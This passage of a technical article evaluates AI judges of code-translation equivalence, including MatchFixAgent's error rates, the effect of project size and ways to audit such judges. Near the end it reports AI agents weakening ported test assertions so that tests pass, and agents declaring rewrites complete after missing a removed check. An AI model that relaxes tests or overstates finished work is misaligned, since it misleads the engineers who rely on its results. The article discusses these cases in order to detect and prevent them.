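MatchFixAgent gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, and the earlier systems on 71.6%. Most of the gap comes from AlphaTrans, which gave no verdict on 584 pairs. In one of its projects, commons-fileupload, it could judge only 20 of the 192 methods. Judging untested code is useful, but this measure counts wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a judge that guessed every time would score 100%.

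The two sides gave the same verdict on 72.8% of the pairs that both judged. The last column of this table gives the results of a human review of some of the disagreements:

| Earlier system | Pairs | Judged by both | Same verdict | Disagreements that MatchFixAgent got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | 192 | 190 | 63.7% | 37 of 44 (84.1%) |
| AlphaTrans | 1,346 | 758 | 69.3% | 25 of 34 (73.5%) |
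| Skel | 337 | 294 | 79.3% | 23 of 43 (53.5%) |
| RustRepoTrans | 344 | 329 | 80.2% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| All | 2,219 | 1,571 | 72.8% | 88 of 145 (60.7%) |

An agent with a high rate of agreement can still often be wrong when it disagrees. The agent agreed most often with RustRepoTrans, but was wrong in 21 of the 24 disagreements that people reviewed there.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe the 1,346 AlphaTrans pairs as a random sample, but the counts match those for the complete set of methods in four of AlphaTrans's ten projects. These four Java libraries supply about three-fifths of all the pairs, so the overall figures depend heavily on them.

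### Reviewing the disagreements

MatchFixAgent and the earlier system disagreed 428 times. From each project, Ibrahimzada and colleagues randomly chose up to five pairs that only MatchFixAgent had called "not equivalent" and up to five that only the earlier system had. They dropped the 11 restructured RustRepoTrans translations and three Oxidizer cases in which they couldn't switch on the stand-ins, which left 145 pairs.

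Two authors reviewed each case separately, then resolved their disagreements together. They initially disagreed on about one case in six, so these pairs were hard for people to judge too.

The reviewers decided only whether the "not equivalent" verdict was correct. If it wasn't, they ruled for the side that had answered "equivalent". They didn't search for other differences that both sides might have missed, so some of the "equivalent" verdicts they upheld may still be wrong.

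The paper pools the two kinds of error, but another of its results makes it possible to separate them. When checking the agent's repairs, Ibrahimzada and colleagues counted 49 disagreements in which it had correctly answered "not equivalent". The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| MatchFixAgent's verdict | Reviewed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not equivalent | 92 | 49 | 43 (47%) |
| Equivalent | 53 | 39 | 14 (26%) |

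In three-quarters of the agent's errors in these cases, it judged an equivalent translation "not equivalent". In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, by contrast, every "not equivalent" verdict was right. One reason may be the strict definition of equivalence in MatchFixAgent's prompt. Another possible reason is that all 92 translations had already passed the earlier system's tests, so few of them would have had obvious faults.

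The 145 cases also allow a fairer comparison between MatchFixAgent and Claude Code working alone than the agreed pairs did. Claude Code was right on 42 of the 88 cases that MatchFixAgent got right and on 32 of the 57 that it got wrong, for a total of 74 of 145, or 51%. MatchFixAgent was right on 61%. This ten-point gap is much smaller than the 42-point gap on the agreed pairs.

### What caused the wrong verdicts

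Ibrahimzada and colleagues sorted the agent's 57 errors by cause:

| Cause | Oxidizer, AlphaTrans and Skel | RustRepoTrans |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 23 | 7 |
| Infeasible input | 7 | – |
| Missed input | 4 | 6 |
| Over-strict definition | – | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 21 |

The largest group, hallucination, usually means that a model stated something false about the code. Most of the 30 hallucinations must have led to false alarms. There were only 14 false equivalences, and missed inputs caused ten of them, so at most four hallucinations can have led to a verdict of "equivalent". In the other 26 or more, the agent rejected a translation because of a difference that didn't exist or didn't matter.

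The agent can run tests, which should reveal when a difference it reports isn't real, but its instructions don't require a failing test before it rejects a pair. Requiring an input on which the two programs differ would probably remove many of these errors, though not those caused by infeasible inputs.

The earlier systems were wrong in the other 88 cases, for different reasons. In 42, the project's tests lacked an input that would have exposed the fault. In 27, the system changed a value while converting it between languages. For example, Oxidizer sometimes turned a Go rune into a different character in Rust, so the two functions received different inputs. Another 11 errors came from overly strict definitions, and the remaining eight had other causes.

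### When both sides make the same mistake

Ibrahimzada and colleagues also reviewed 110 pairs for which MatchFixAgent and the earlier system had given the same verdict, again with at most five from each project. The shared verdict was "equivalent" for 88 pairs and "not equivalent" for 22. The two reviewers agreed on 95.5% of the pairs and concluded that four of the shared verdicts (3.6%) were wrong.

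One of the four was a false equivalence from Oxidizer's set. The functions look up words in a map that gives each word a number. This is a simplified version:

```go
func wordIDs(words []string, ids map[string]int) []int {
    var out []int
    for _, w := range words {
        out = append(out, ids[w])
    }
    return out
}
```

```rust
fn word_ids(words: &[String], ids: &HashMap<String, i32>)
    -> Result<Vec<i32>, String> {
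    let mut out = Vec::new();
    for w in words {
        let id = ids.get(w).ok_or("word not found")?;
        out.push(*id);
    }
    Ok(out)
}
```

If a word isn't in the map, Go's `ids[w]` returns 0 and the loop continues. In Rust, `get` returns `None`, and the `?` operator makes the function stop and return an error. Suppose the map contains only "cat", with the value 7. Given the words "cat" and "dog", the Go function returns 7 and 0, while the Rust function returns no numbers.

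The two functions agree whenever every word is in the map. Ibrahimzada and colleagues blame insufficient testing by both systems. A single test with a word missing from the map would have revealed the difference. But the Go code has no error handling to draw attention to this case, so it gives little reason to test it.

Another of the four was a false inequivalence from RustRepoTrans. Both functions divide the current time by the length of a time slot, and the translation was correct. But an error elsewhere in the project stopped the code from compiling, and both sides rejected the pair. Rabbi and colleagues also found wrong verdicts caused by build problems.

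Two judges that rely on the same tests or the same build can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had checked the code in unrelated ways.

### An estimate of the overall error rate

Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, and they acknowledge that they have no measure of the agent's true accuracy. Their two reviews nevertheless allow a rough calculation, which is not in the paper. It multiplies the share of agreements by the agent's accuracy on them, and adds the same product for disagreements:

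**0.728 × 0.964 + 0.272 × 0.607 ≈ 0.87**

By this estimate, the agent was wrong on about 13% of the pairs that both sides judged, or roughly 210 of 1,571. About 170 of those would be pairs on which the two sides disagreed, and about 40 would be pairs on which they agreed.

The small samples alone leave a margin of about three percentage points in either direction. The sampling also gave small projects too much weight. The authors reviewed ten of the 125 disagreements in Commons-validator and the only one in the Python module colorsys. Weighting each of the four sources by its number of disagreements raises the share of disagreements the agent judged correctly from 60.7% to about 63%, and the overall estimate stays at 87%.

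This average combines sources with very different error rates. If 3.6% of the agreements are wrong in every source, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 8% for Oxidizer's pairs, 11% for AlphaTrans's, 12% for Skel's and 20% for RustRepoTrans's.

The estimate also leaves out 630 pairs, more than a quarter of the total, on which only MatchFixAgent gave a verdict, and nobody reviewed a sample of them. Many are methods that no test reaches, which is where a team would most want an agent's opinion. The error rate on these methods could be higher, because the agent had no existing tests to build on, or lower, because many of the untested methods in AlphaTrans's projects only store or return a value.

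Pooling the two kinds of error into one 13% rate is a more serious problem for anyone acting on a verdict. Most errors in the disagreements were false inequivalences, so probably fewer than 13% of the "equivalent" verdicts were wrong and more than 13% of the "not equivalent" ones. The paper doesn't say how many of the 428 disagreements went each way, so the exact rate for each verdict can't be calculated.

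Finally, the reviewers had helped develop the agent, and the agent judged each pair only once. Ibrahimzada and colleagues expect that a second run would change some individual verdicts but leave the totals about the same. This seems likely with 2,219 pairs, but stable totals are of little help to a team that needs the right verdict on a particular function.

### Other models

Ibrahimzada and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model and Codex as the coding agent. They used 96 pairs, 58 equivalent and 38 not equivalent according to the earlier verdicts. MatchFixAgent's verdicts matched the earlier ones about 73% of the time with either set-up, although Codex explored the projects less and decided sooner.

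The paper tested Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which it dates to February 2026, on all 2,219 pairs. The model agreed with the earlier verdicts on 71.6% of the pairs, close to Claude's 72.8%, and gave no verdict on 59, compared with Claude's 18.

Nobody reviewed the verdicts from either run, so their accuracy is unknown. The two runs had similar totals, but their verdicts differed. On Python's heapq module, Qwen agreed with the earlier system on 91% of the pairs and Claude on 59%. On the html module, Qwen agreed on 60% and Claude on 79%.

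There seems to be no published run of MatchFixAgent with a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare two pieces of code in the same language.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on pairs of patches, or proposed code changes, for the same bug. The agent could read the whole project but not run it, and had to decide whether both patches would give the same test results. For 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

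| Instructions | Different results, but judged the same | Same results, but judged different |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer freely | 15 of 70 | 22 of 100 |
| Fill in a template that requires evidence | 12 of 70 | 7 of 100 |

The template required the agent to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code. It prevented most of the wrong verdicts that two patches were not equivalent, but few of the wrong verdicts that they were. Most of the wrong "equivalent" verdicts that remained came from code paths the agent hadn't followed or test checks it had overlooked.

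On a separate set of 200 patches, Opus 4.5 with the template was right 93% of the time. Some of its errors came from guessing what a library function does from its name. In others, it noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that it would not affect any test.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent called FEAgent. One copy of the model predicts what the first program does on a chosen input, and another copy does the same for the second program without seeing the first program. Ordinary code then compares the predictions and returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

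FEAgent failed to confirm the published label on 230 of 1,200 pairs of Python programs from EquiBench. Kachroo and colleagues then ran the programs and found a counterexample for 216 of these pairs, all labeled "equivalent". In one pair, both programs add up the first n decimal digits of a divided by b. For 10 divided by 3 and n = 16, the first uses exact long division and returns 48, the sum of sixteen threes. The second uses a floating-point number, whose last digit is rounded to 5, and returns 50.

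In two of EquiBench's categories, more than half of the pairs labelled equivalent have such counterexamples. If the contests permit the inputs in those counterexamples, some of the answers that earlier studies counted as model errors on these pairs may have been correct.

The same agent, FEAgent, compared the official fixes with 331 patches that had passed all their tests, and reported 109 of the patches as "inequivalent". Running the code confirmed 94 of these reports (86%). The researchers didn't check the patches that FEAgent had accepted, so the study gives almost no information about how many differences it missed.

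### How to audit a judge

A team can measure its own judge by having people review a few hundred verdicts. The sample should include agreements with the existing tests, disagreements, and functions without tests. In this invented example, a judge has given verdicts on 2,000 functions, and reviewers have checked 380 of them:

| Judge's verdict | Existing tests | Functions | Reviewed | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in total |
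|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | pass | 1,400 | 100 | 3 | 42 |
| Equivalent | fail | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Equivalent | none | 240 | 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Not equivalent | pass | 120 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Not equivalent | fail | 150 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| Not equivalent | none | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |

The estimate for each row is the error rate in the sample multiplied by the number of functions in the row. In total, 156 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, or about 8%. The error rate is 5% for "equivalent" verdicts (81 of 1,700) and 25% for "not equivalent" verdicts (75 of 300). More than half of the wrong "equivalent" verdicts are in the first row, where the judge and the tests agree, so a team that reviewed only disagreements would miss them.

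Of the 306 faulty translations in the table, the judge correctly rejected 225 and accepted 81, so it missed about 26%. A team deciding whether to release the new program needs this figure as well as the 5%.

If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen "equivalent" verdicts and find no mistakes, the judge's true error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as 3%.

Two people should review each pair without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for a model that decides whether a reported security flaw matches a known one. Two doctoral students independently labelled 50 random cases and agreed on all of them. The model gave the same answer on 48 and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. The researchers then checked every match the model had accepted in the whole study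 and found one that was wrong. In Rabbi and colleagues' study of failed translations, three people each reviewed different cases, so no one could measure how often they would have disagreed.

An audit should count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones. *Veritas* (2026), which tests model-written programs for checking other agents' work, penalises both equally in its score. One system had the best agreement on the cases it judged but a very low overall score, because it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 cases. This scoring makes sense if every case needs an automatic answer, but in a migration a person can check the undecided functions.

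When a team tests a judge, the results apply only to the model and prompt it used. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measured how often five models accepted faulty code and rejected correct code under three prompts. Asking for an explanation cut one model's false acceptances to zero on two benchmarks, but the model also rejected more correct code. A team that changes the prompt or the model should therefore rerun the judge on the pairs its reviewers have already labelled, and add some new pairs in case it tuned the prompt to the old ones.

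## What happens to verdicts as projects grow

Ibrahimzada and colleagues conclude that an agent working alone finds translations harder to judge as projects grow. They base this on the test of Claude Code alone on the 1,091 pairs where MatchFixAgent and the earlier systems had agreed. It matched 57.7% of the agreed verdicts on average, but only 25% on iceberg-java, the largest project at 592,793 lines.

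As a project grows, an agent would produce more wrong verdicts even if it stayed equally accurate on each function, because it would have more functions to judge. The agent might also become less accurate on each function, but the evidence that size itself causes this is weak.

### The single agent's results by project

MatchFixAgent's own score on these pairs is 100% by design, so only the single agent's scores could reveal an effect of size. Ibrahimzada gives them for each project in the dissertation that includes this work. The scores in each row below run from the smallest project to the largest:

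| Source of the pairs | Lines per project | Single agent's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skel | 120–1,206 | 57, 92, 54, 82, 80, 79, 53, 61 |
| Oxidizer | 314–1,241 | 100, 50, 46, 57, 54, 60 |
| AlphaTrans | 3,567–41,605 | 50, 55, 54, 49 |
| RustRepoTrans | 4,231–592,793 | 48, 64, 41, 44, 33, 25 |

The overall average of 57.7% weights every project equally, so the eight pairs from histogram count as much as the 225 from commons-validator. Weighting projects by their number of agreed pairs lowers the average to about 53%.

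Accuracy clearly falls with project size only among the six RustRepoTrans projects. Across all 24 projects, the rank correlation between size and accuracy is −0.61, where −1 would mean that every larger project had a lower score. Without RustRepoTrans it is −0.39, and a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine among 18 projects if size had no effect. The four AlphaTrans projects score within seven points of each other, although the largest is nearly twelve times the size of the smallest.

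Size isn't the only thing that changes from one RustRepoTrans project to the next. The source language varies, and so does the share of correct translations:

| Project | Lines | Agreed pairs | Share agreed to be equivalent | Single agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charset | 4,231 | 25 | 52% | 48% |
| crypto-c | 5,922 | 11 | 64% | 64% |
| deltachat | 23,116 | 92 | 35% | 41% |
| iceberg-py | 49,746 | 35 | 29% | 44% |
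| crypto-java | 110,261 | 86 | 34% | 33% |
| iceberg-java | 592,793 | 15 | 20% | 25% |

The pair counts include a few that the test left out. An agent that called every pair equivalent would score the percentage in the fourth column, which is close to the real score in every project except iceberg-py. The published results don't include the agent's individual verdicts, so it isn't clear whether the agent did this. It can't have on the AlphaTrans projects, where it got only about half right even though 88% of the agreed pairs were equivalent. But the decline within RustRepoTrans could come from the rising share of faulty translations rather than the rising number of lines.

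The iceberg-java score is also based on very few pairs. A score of exactly 25% requires the number of pairs to be a multiple of four, so the agent judged at most 12 and got at most three right. For three out of 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, and the upper end is almost as high as the average for all projects.

The fairer comparison, on the 145 reviewed disagreements, can't show whether project size matters either, because the researchers didn't break down the single agent's results by project.

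### MatchFixAgent's errors and project size

The error estimates from the human reviews allow a rough comparison for MatchFixAgent itself. The third column below gives the average prompt length for its error-handling analysis. The prompt contains fixed instructions and the two functions, so a longer prompt means longer functions.

| Source of the pairs | Average lines per project | Average prompt (tokens) | Estimated wrong verdicts |
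|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | 700 | 938 | 8% |
| AlphaTrans | 29,000 | 726 | 11% |
| Skel | 500 | 852 | 12% |
| RustRepoTrans | 131,000 | 1,111 | 20% |

The average AlphaTrans project is more than 50 times the size of the average Skel project, yet the estimated error rates are about the same. Across the four sources, the estimated error rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with function length either.

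RustRepoTrans has the highest error rate, but it also has the largest projects, the longest functions and many translations that people restructured. Six of its errors came from an over-strict definition. If those verdicts were counted as correct, the estimated error rate would fall from 20% to about 15%, still the highest of the four. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute the greater number of hallucinations and missed inputs to the projects' size and complexity, but they didn't test the two separately.

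Larger projects aren't always more complex. *f2x50* (2026), a benchmark for translating Fortran projects, sorts its projects into three levels of complexity by size, dependence between modules and use of advanced language features. The levels overlap in size, so some simpler projects are longer than some more complex ones.

### Longer functions

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if a program always satisfies a stated property. The base model detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 30.4% in programs of 101–200 lines. Its accuracy on programs that did satisfy the property stayed fairly stable as length increased. Training on records of faulty runs raised the detection rates to 91.7% and 57.1%, but the gap between short and long programs remained large. If judging equivalence works similarly,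 longer functions would mainly cause models to judge more faulty translations equivalent to their source.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), nine models also became worse at repairing programs as the programs got longer. But *SoK* (2025), which examined how well models detect security flaws, found that they did better on longer functions. This may be because a longer function contains more of the code needed to recognise the flaw. Harder problems also often need longer programs, so an apparent effect of length may be an effect of difficulty, which lowered o4-mini's accuracy on PolyHuman.

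A large project doesn't necessarily have long functions. The AlphaTrans projects have the shortest prompts in the table above, probably because many of their methods only store or return a value.

### Behaviour that depends on distant code

The closest thing to a controlled test of this cause involves bugs rather than translations. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted known types of bug into six Java projects and asked agents to write a test that exposed each one. The agents received each bug's type and location, and had to find an input and a series of calls that would reach the bug and produce a visible failure.

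Qi and colleagues grouped the cases by how many different functions ran in an existing test that exposed the bug. The lowest group had up to 40 functions and the highest had 121–150. With the type of bug and the amount of added complexity held fixed, the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% to 52% as the number of functions grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 36 percentage points.

A judge faces a similar task when it suspects that two functions behave differently and needs an input that shows the difference. If it can't construct one, it may accept a faulty translation or reject a correct one. The best models of December 2026 are well ahead of both models in the study and probably succeed more often. But even a strong agent has more to set up when a hundred other functions must run before the one it's testing.

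Putting the whole project in the prompt doesn't solve this. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models about 64,000 tokens of code that always included the relevant files. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Both are small models, but larger ones also have trouble with long prompts. In *SciCoQA* (2026), models looked for differences between scientific papers and their code. GPT-5 found 77.5% of them when the relevant file came early in the prompt and 50.7% when it came late, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 64.4% to 37.3%.

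An agent can avoid much of this by reading only the files it needs. Raju and colleagues found that successful agents usually kept their context below 20,000–30,000 tokens. The amount of code an agent must read to judge one function therefore probably matters more than the project's total size. A self-contained function in iceberg-java could be easier to judge than a function that calls ten others in a 1,000-line program.

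### Failed builds and time limits

The more code a project has, the more likely it is that some of it doesn't compile. Rust's compiler builds a whole crate (a library or program) at once, so a type error in one function prevents every test in that crate from running. MatchFixAgent and RustRepoTrans both rejected the correct time-slot function for this reason. A judge could have copied the function and the constant it uses into a small separate crate and tested it there.

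Large projects also take longer to explore. The researchers chose the 1,000-second limit after timing 300 samples. With Claude, MatchFixAgent gave no verdict on six of the 25 iceberg-java pairs and four of the 44 iceberg-py pairs, which together make up ten of its 18 missing verdicts. But it reached a verdict on all 97 pairs from crypto-java, the second-largest project.

How thoroughly the agent explores also affects how many pairs get no verdict. With Qwen3-Next, only one iceberg-java pair had none. On the RustRepoTrans pairs, Qwen3-Next's test agent took 149 seconds on average, compared with 402 for Claude's. A longer time limit would probably recover some of the missing verdicts.

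### How errors add up

Even if accuracy doesn't change with size, a larger project gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Let n be the number of functions the judge accepts, and p the share of its "equivalent" verdicts that are false. Then:

**expected number of faulty functions accepted = n × p**

**chance that every accepted function is correct = (1 − p)ⁿ**

The second formula assumes that the errors are independent. If p is 1%, the judge accepts 0.1 faulty functions on average when n is 10, and the chance that all ten are correct is 90%. When n is 100, it accepts one on average, and the chance that all are correct is 37%.

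Of the 88 reviewed pairs that both sides had called equivalent, between one and three were false equivalences. This gives a first estimate of 1.1% to 3.4% for p, the probability that an accepted function is faulty. MatchFixAgent accepted 483 functions in commons-validator, so at those rates about 5 to 16 of them would be faulty. Even at 1.1%, the chance that none is faulty would be only 0.4%.

This is probably too low, because MatchFixAgent and AlphaTrans agreed on only 191 of the 483 functions. AlphaTrans had rejected another 69 and given no verdict on 223. Applying the 26% error rate that reviewers found for such disagreements to the 69 gives a fuller estimate:

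| AlphaTrans's verdict | Functions MatchFixAgent accepted | Assumed share wrong | Expected faulty functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 191 | 1.1–3.4% | 2–7 |
| Not equivalent | 69 | 26% | 18 |
| None | 223 | 1.1–26% | 3–59 |
| Total | 483 | | 23–84 |

The estimate has a wide range because nobody reviewed the functions on which AlphaTrans gave no verdict. The error rate on those functions could lie outside the range assumed for it. Reviewing a sample of them would improve the estimate more than reviewing additional agreements.

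For a team to expect fewer than one faulty function among 483, p must be below about 0.2%. To establish that with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 1,450 "equivalent" verdicts and find no errors. This project has only a third that many, so auditing it alone can't establish such a low rate.

Errors may also share a cause, as when Bun's porting guide recommended a faulty pattern. A shared cause doesn't change the expected number of errors for a given p, but it makes the actual number harder to predict, so one project might have no such errors and another dozens.

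### Functions that are each right but fail together

A project can fail even if a judge has correctly accepted every function. The judge may have allowed a difference in one function that another function can't handle. For example, these Java methods search a list of names:

```java
int find(List<String> names, String name) {
    return names.indexOf(name);
}

boolean known(List<String> names, String name) {
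    return find(names, name) != -1;
}
```

And this is a possible Python translation:

```python
def find(names, name):
    return names.index(name) if name in names else None

def known(names, name):
    return find(names, name) != -1
```

Java's `indexOf` returns −1 if the name isn't in the list. The Python `find` returns `None`, which a judge could reasonably accept as the usual way to report a missing value in Python. A judge could also accept `known`, which checks that the result of `find` isn't −1, after testing it with a stand-in for `find` that returns −1. But when the two Python functions run together, `known` returns `True` for every name, because `None` isn't equal to −1.

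Separate verdicts imply a correct program only if they all use the same rules for matching values between the languages and every call in the program stays within the inputs for which the judge accepted the function. Running `known` with the real `find` would have exposed the fault at once.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in their ReCodeAgent study. An earlier agent had correctly translated `writechar`, a C function that prints a character, but some of the translated calls passed it an `int` and others a `char`. C converts between the two automatically, while Rust treats them as different types, so the program didn't compile.

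Mismatches between separately translated parts are common when models translate code piece by piece. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026), function signatures that didn't match what the rest of the code required accounted for 53% of failed translations of whole classes. *DepWareTrans* (2026) tested file-by-file translation on several repositories. In the two with the most problems, nearly all failures involved links between files. In a large industrial repository, feedback raised the share of files that compiled from 22% to 38%, but it raised test success only from 8.5% to 9.4%.

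One fault can also hide whether many other functions work. In AlphaTrans's translation of commons-cli, 196 of 257 functions (76%) passed when tested separately, but only 35 of the project's 381 tests (9%) passed. The Java class `CommandLine` restricts which code can create its objects, but the Python version raised an error whenever any code tried to create one. Most test classes needed such an object, so only 66 tests could run.

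A developer-written test in the AlphaTrans projects runs 27 methods on average. If each method had an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 27 would be correct in 76% of tests, and at 97% this would fall to 44%. The faults aren't independent, though, because many tests use the same methods. A low pass rate can therefore come from many faulty methods or from one that many tests use.

The number of callers affects which functions a team should check first. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) found that most of the files it studied had few dependents, while a small number had many. A short function with 200 callers may deserve more scrutiny than a long one with a single caller.

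Agents left to themselves don't necessarily choose the right code to examine. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* (2026), agents that had found an error tended to concentrate on a small group of functions. When progress stalled, the cause was usually somewhere else. A list of every function, with its callers and current verdict, would make it easier to direct agents to code they haven't examined.

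The list of functions to check should come from the source project, because a judge that receives only translation pairs never sees a function that nobody translated. In *CodeMeepo*, Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "silently unfinished port" for a translation that looks complete but lacks required behaviour. In their system, a separate agent that can't edit code compares the two projects and reports missing parts and placeholders. Each gap then becomes a new task for the translator.

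The list also has to record when code changes. If an agent accepts a function after running it with five others, and someone later repairs one of the five, the earlier test results no longer apply to the current program. The judge should then rerun the tests for the repaired function and for everything that calls it, directly or indirectly.

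## Checking the judge against the original program

While the old program still runs, a team can compare it with the new one by differential testing, treat the old program's results as correct, and have agents investigate the differences. The agents then start from a difference that testing has already found, instead of searching the code of both programs for one.

Anthropic and Google used this method in three migrations described in 2026. The accounts come from the companies or from news reports based on what they published, and both companies sell the models that translated the code.

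### Testing the tests

The comparison is only as reliable as its checks, so a team has to test the checks first. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, July 2026) gives a procedure.

Claude first sorts the existing tests into two groups. Some use the program from outside, for example by running a command and reading its output. Others call internal functions that the new version may not have. Claude rewrites the outside tests to run on either version, and other agents check that the rewriting hasn't weakened them.

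The team then runs the rewritten tests on the original program, where they must all pass. The original is right by definition, so a failure means the test or the set-up is wrong. This check would catch many mistakes like those Rabbi and colleagues found when a model converted Python tests into Java. Finally, the team runs the tests on deliberately broken code, where they must fail.

The second run is necessary because a test that checks nothing also passes on the original. Take this invented function, which charges 5 for delivery and nothing for orders of 50 or more:

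```python
def delivery(total):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the original test checks that `delivery(50) == 0` and `delivery(20) == 5`, while the rewritten test checks that `delivery(50) == 0` and `delivery(20) > 0`. Both pass on this function. Three broken versions give these results:

| Deliberate fault | Original test | Rewritten test |
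|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | fails | fails |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | fails | passes |
| the check for negative totals is gone | passes | passes |

The second fault exposes the weaker assertion, which counting assertions would miss because both tests have two. The third fault exposes a gap in the original test that even a perfect conversion would keep. A rewritten test should fail on every broken version that the original test fails on, and the team should add new tests for the faults that neither test catches.

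Planting a fault is also a way to test an agent that reviews code. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a software company tried this on rewrites of its own TypeScript code. It removed one behavioural check from a finished rewrite, then gave an agent the code and the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check.

When the code had only moved to new files, with the old and new versions side by side in the log, agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. In a rewrite of 2,782 lines, agents across 12 models restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete. Length may not be the main reason for the difference, because agents restored the check in all 11 sessions of another rewrite, which kept each old check as one matching rule. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of this one-to-one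 match, but it suggests that agents notice a missing check more easily when each old check should have a visible counterpart.

These rewrites stayed within one language, but an idiomatic translation into another language also loses much of its line-by-line resemblance to the source. Running both programs to compare their behavior doesn't require that resemblance.

### A port with seven scenarios

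The Bun port had a large test suite that could run on both versions, but most projects don't have one. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger, co-lead of Anthropic Labs, worked without one when he used hundreds of agents to move an internal tool from Python to TypeScript over a weekend. The new version has 165,000 lines.

Krieger chose seven realistic scenarios and treated any change in behaviour as a bug. Claude wrote a small script that ran each scenario on both versions and compared the results. A separate agent worked on fixing each failing scenario, and the cycle continued until all seven passed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

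Claude also designed a larger set of tests that used the whole program. It ran them overnight, fixed what broke and repeated this for four nights. According to the guide, this found small problems that no one would have predicted by listing scenarios. The guide doesn't report how many problems the tests found or how many faults users found later, so the port's error rate is unknown.

Under the strict rule, Krieger didn't have to decide which differences mattered, but did have to copy the old program's bugs. A team that has a model write new tests should still take the expected results from the old program. If the model works them out from the translation, a test can pass because its expected result contains the same mistake as the translation.

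Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the instructions and discarding the translation after each of the first two runs. The guide recommends a similar approach on a smaller scale. When one kind of failure keeps recurring, the team should change the translation rule behind it and regenerate the affected files, because fixing each file separately would leave the faulty rule in place for later files.

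### Why 98% of tests passed but only a quarter of the traffic matched

Customers' software and Anthropic's own apps use the company's Messages API to send messages to Claude and receive replies. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company moved the API from Python. Traffic had grown about 1,800 times between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and a Rust version would need much less processor time per request.

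Claude wrote a first version of the API's central code in about a week. Testing and human review then took months, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports. Anthropic announced on 25 November that the migration was complete and had cut processor use by about 70%.

Anthropic compares software with sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Translating a well-tested program is similar, but users of a live service may depend on behaviour that no test covers. Writing the new version can then be easier than checking that it is correct.

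In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests, but its results matched the Python version's on only about a quarter of the production inputs that Anthropic compared. The two figures can differ this much because engineers usually write each test to check one behaviour, while a single common difference between the versions can cause mismatches on most production inputs.

The following invented example produces both figures from only four differences:

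| Difference in the new version | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|
| writes a number as `1.0` instead of `1` | 50% |
| leaves out one event when it sends a reply in parts | 40% |
| rounds a value differently | 12% |
| words an error message differently | 5% |

If the differences occur independently of each other, the share of requests that match is:

**0.50 × 0.60 × 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25**

If each difference makes five of 1,000 tests fail, the pass rate is 98%. Fixing the first difference alone would double the match rate to 50% but raise the pass rate only to 98.5%.

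A low match rate therefore doesn't mean most of the code is wrong. Some differences may also be harmless, such as `1.0` for `1` if every customer's software reads the two the same way. But a high match rate can hide a serious fault. A difference that affects one request in 100,000 barely changes the percentage, yet it would cause 100 wrong replies a day on a service that handles ten million daily requests.

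Tests also tend to cover only the behaviour that engineers thought of. Suppose the documentation requires `max_tokens`, the maximum length of a reply, to be a number, but a customer's program sends it as text, `"100"`. A Python library may convert the text into a number, while a Rust library rejects the request. Engineers might never think to test this, but the customer's program would stop working on the day of the switch to Rust.

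### Assertions that became weaker

The 98% pass rate also depended on what the tests checked. Claude had ported tests along with the code, and an audit found more than 100 weakened assertions in them. Any that remained in April would have inflated the rate.

For example, suppose a Python test sends an invalid request and checks the reply:

```python
assert response.status == 400
assert response.error_type == "invalid_request_error"
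```

A weakened Rust version might contain only this:

```rust
assert!(response.status >= 400);
```

Status 400 means the request was wrong, while 500 means the server failed. The Rust test accepts either. Many programs automatically retry after a 500 but not after a 400, so a customer's program could keep sending a request that can never succeed.

An agent that must make a failing test pass can change either the program or the test, and relaxing the test is often quicker. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found little sign of this in ReCodeAgent's translated tests, but the audit at Anthropic suggests that other teams shouldn't count on the same result. One precaution is to stop the agents that repair the program from editing its tests. If a test is wrong, the agent can propose a change, and another agent can run the changed test on the original program.

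### Comparing the two versions on live traffic

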